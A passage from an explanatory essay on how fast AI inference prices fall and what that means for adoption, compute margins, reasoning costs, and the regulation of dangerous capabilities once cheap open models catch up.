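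The compute margin also leaves out people who use ChatGPT for free (Fortune, 2025). *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) includes them. It estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion running its models, for a margin of about 30%, down from about 40% in 2024. It also estimates that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's spending on running its models in 2025.

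So investors do help pay for free use. They also pay for research, since Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-5 probably didn't earn back its development costs while it was OpenAI's main model. But free users don't pay a price per token, and although a constant subsidy keeps prices low, the subsidy would have to keep growing to make them fall year after year.

Subsidies can also lower prices only so far. Anthropic seems to have sold at a heavy loss in 2024, when its compute margin was about −90%, according to *OpenAI's artificial intelligence operational efficiency continues to improve* (2025), a secondhand summary of The Information's reporting. If a company went from a 70% margin to that one, its price for every dollar it spent on running its models would fall from $3.33 to 53 cents. That would be a one-time 6.3-fold cut. At 13-fold a year, prices fall that far in about nine months.

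Competition can also push prices down by removing high margins, and the MIT figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. The yearly price decline for all models was about 1.2 times as large as for open models alone on GPQA Diamond, and 2.5 times as large on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking margins on closed models. If they are right, competition explains a noticeable part of the decline in mathematics but very little in science.

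The margin figures stop in 2025, before OpenAI's large price cuts of 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the September cuts to more efficient inference and caching, but OpenAI hasn't published the cost data needed to check this.

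## What falling prices imply for the spread of AI

In the same November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that AI "at around today's capability levels" should "diffuse everywhere". It wanted most developers, open-source models and nearly all uses of existing AI to face minimal new regulation, and it objected to separate rules in each of the 50 US states. OpenAI linked this position to the view that AI is a "normal technology", which society can handle with ordinary policy tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute that April. OpenAI expected governments to need much closer coordination for superintelligence, for example against bioterrorism.

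OpenAI gives the 40-fold figure earlier in the post and doesn't draw on it when discussing diffusion or regulation. Its other remarks suggest that price isn't the main obstacle to AI's spread. It called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense", and it expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because people's habits change slowly even with much better tools.

AI should still spread further as it gets cheaper. How much further depends on how fast the price falls and on the task's other costs.

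### A $100 task

Suppose a task costs $100 when a model first becomes able to do it. The table shows how that cost would fall at OpenAI's rate, at Epoch AI's 2026 average, and at roughly the rate the MIT group found for science questions.

| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | Time to reach $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | $2.50 | 6 cents | 15 months |
| 13-fold | $7.70 | 59 cents | 22 months |
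| 5-fold | $20 | $4 | 34 months |

How fast prices fall matters most when someone wants to do a task a great many times. CatalystNeuro's examples are reading every scientific paper on a topic and checking large numbers of contracts, where a model only has to be good enough. A million such tasks would cost $100 million at the start, so hardly anyone would order them. Two years later they would cost about $62,000 at the fastest rate of decline, $590,000 at the middle one and $4 million at the slowest. A university department might be able to pay $62,000, but probably not $4 million.

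The rate at which AI prices fall hardly affects whether a firm adopts AI when a person has to check each result. If an hour of checking by a professional costs $80, the whole job costs $80.06, $80.59 or $84 after two years, depending on the rate. Connecting a model to a company's records and insuring against its mistakes also cost money, and neither cost falls 13-fold a year.

Even where price determines whether AI is used, a slower decline in price may only delay its use. If a task becomes worth doing with AI at $1, the price would reach that level less than seven months later falling 13-fold a year than falling 40-fold.

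### Do new capabilities stay expensive?

The starting price could also keep rising. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that recent progress has come largely from using more computation on each question, which adds to the cost of every answer.

Ord's argument concerns reasoning models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct answers. This training makes a model's answers somewhat better for a given length of reasoning, and also teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumed it was built on.

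| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Having more customers lowers a developer's training cost per customer, but not its inference cost per answer. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Ord lists other companies' models as further work.

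Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. He uses the slopes in OpenAI's launch chart for o1, where multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could afford large early increases because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5.

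In his reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot. But he doubts that the high cost lasts, because the cost of a fixed capability soon falls. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips.

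His example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT‑5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost 9-fold in eight months, but the newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold. That is a decline of about 5-fold a year, much slower than the 40-fold OpenAI claimed.

Denain puts the general rate of decline "very roughly" at 5- to 10-fold a year. He considers Epoch AI's 2025 price study less than ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contaminated benchmarks. He adds that the decline might slow, because models may need some minimum size to work well as agents, and that it might look faster than it is, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

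Denain's reply works well for customers who can wait. If longer reasoning makes a new capability 30 times as expensive, a 40-fold annual fall in price cancels the increase in 11 months, a 13-fold fall in 16 months and a 5-fold fall in 25 months. Customers who always want the newest capability bear the burden Ord describes permanently, because they always buy before the price has fallen that far.

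Denain also questions the evidence for Ord's claim about training. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, so the slopes are estimated from a few points, and better training methods may have improved the slopes since.

### Cheaper tasks and bigger bills

Total spending rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and people run 52 times as many tasks, they spend four times as much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal.

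With AI, spending can also rise because buyers move to newer models and longer tasks. OpenAI's own researchers are an extreme case. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day.

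These researchers don't pay for the tokens they use, and OpenAI valued those tokens at list prices, which are higher than the cost of producing them. The figures therefore show how much AI people will use when someone else pays and the work suits it. They are a poor guide to what an ordinary office would buy.

Anthropic's compute spending is also growing, by about 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It also reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualized revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

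The number of agents the chips can support depends on which models people run. Stewart cites an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 at once, or 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. It is unclear whether people would have enough work for 1.9 billion agents.

### The cost of a successful outcome

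By July 2026, OpenAI preferred a different measure from the one in its November post. Sarah Friar wrote that customers want a contract reviewed or a support problem solved, and that the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome". That cost includes time, retries, human oversight and errors.

A simple version, which assumes that a person checks every attempt and catches every failure, is:

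cost per success = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

In a hypothetical case, checking each answer costs $20. A cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $40.20. A stronger model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time, so each success costs $23.16, which makes it the better buy at 20 times the price. A 13-fold fall in the cheap model's price would cut its cost per success by only 18 cents, while raising its success rate to 95% would cut it by about $19.

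This measure suits a company that sells expensive models, but it is also closer to what buyers care about. It can improve even when list prices stay the same. Friar reports that better handling of context and earlier reasoning, with no change to the model, raised GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of ARC puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model used one-sixth as many output tokens, or about one-seventeenth as many per point scored.

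Outsiders can't easily calculate this measure because checking and correction happen inside companies, and their cost varies from one workplace to the next. OpenAI hasn't published a yearly rate for it to compare with the 40-fold figure.

### Do organizations set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than how fast its capabilities improve. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want researchers to ask how testing could become faster.

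Individual habits, at least, can change fast. Polling by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

This is awkward for anyone who expects people to take up AI slowly, but it is a weak test of the argument about organizations. A person can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures. Hours of use at work are a better test, and they are still low. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* gives these figures for August 2026:

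- 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI.
- 40.5% of employed people used it for work.
- 5.3% of all working hours involved using it.
- The time it saved came to 2.1% of all working hours.

If workers who use AI work ordinary hours, they use it for about 13% of that time, or five hours in a 40-hour week. Even so, Harvard researchers estimate that generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach a similar level of adoption at work.

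The best evidence that something other than price is holding adoption back is that people who do the same work differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but within most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of them do. People in the same job can generally buy the same models at the same prices, so the differences between them must come largely from other factors, such as employers' rules, training, or whether they trust the results.

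Most private users don't pay for AI. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports, from PNC Bank's card data, that about 2% of US households pay for an AI subscription, usually $20 a month. That share had risen by about 155% in a year, from a very low base. Cheaper inference lets companies offer free users better models or higher limits, though not a lower price, and this may be part of why daily use grew so quickly.

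The evidence mostly supports what Kapoor and colleagues say about organizations, at least through August 2026. It also suggests that an annual price drop of 13-fold or 40-fold would make little difference to most workplaces in the short run. The exception is work that gets little human checking, such as much of the coding at OpenAI, where AI use can grow about as fast as budgets allow.

### When dangerous capabilities become cheap

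Requirements such as a hospital's approval process or a colleague's signature slow the ordinary use of AI. Someone planning a cyberattack may not need either, so such limits do less to prevent misuse.

A company that sells access to a model can still limit dangerous uses, however little it charges, by refusing requests, watching for abuse and closing accounts. It can't limit those uses once people can download an equally capable open model and run it on their own computers. A criminal could prefer the open model because nobody monitors its use. For ordinary customers, Tabarrok may be right that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because those companies' own models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of capability.

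Epoch AI measured how quickly this happens in 2025. It compared the best models overall with the best open models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500. These were the average delays:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena | 12.4 months |

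The true delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The delay is longest on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, which is consistent with such tuning. None of the four measures directly tests for dangerous abilities. A model can answer graduate-level biology questions and still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

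The delay of 6 to 12 months may no longer hold. The newest models in Epoch AI's comparison date from August 2025, and longer reasoning has since made a home computer's limited memory more of a problem. Epoch AI assumed that a model handles about 8,000 tokens at a time, which leaves room on the graphics card for a model of about 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Some reasoning models had already reached an average of 20,000 tokens. At that length, the same calculation leaves room for about 25 billion parameters, though there are ways to save memory.

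A forecast from 2026 also suggests a longer delay. In a talk written up by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that one such card would match GLM‑5.2, a large open model, in about 18 months, or late 2027. The full delay would be longer if the best closed models were ahead of GLM‑5.2 at the time. However, this is one speaker's prediction, and Osman called it conservative.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that open models become somewhat less important if companies rapidly increase the computing they use for each answer. Someone who downloads a model still has to pay to run it, and a capability that needs thousands of dollars of computing per attempt is too expensive for many people who own a gaming card. Falling costs weaken that barrier too. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a $5,000 attempt would cost about $30 after two years. If they fell 5-fold a year, it would cost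 $200.

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that new capabilities would probably become widely available without restrictions in under a year, and that this would complicate regulation. A rule that binds a few leading developers works only while no one else has the capability, because after that anyone determined to avoid the rule can use another developer's model.

Rules based on training compute have a related weakness. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold for the computation used to train a model. Epoch AI points out that regulators must either raise such a threshold over time or deal with a large number of models. But raising it would exempt some models as capable as those the rule once covered, and even if it stays fixed, better training methods can allow a model to reach the same capability with too little computation to be covered.

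Controls on the leading developers can still give defenders time to repair vulnerable software or make other preparations before a capability reaches home computers, roughly 6 to 12 months if the 2025 delays still apply. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want more work on society's resilience to misuse. In its November post, OpenAI makes a similar proposal, modeled on cybersecurity, with monitoring systems and emergency response teams. But it doesn't explain how the light regulation it wants for "today's" AI should apply to later, more dangerous capabilities once they are just as cheap.
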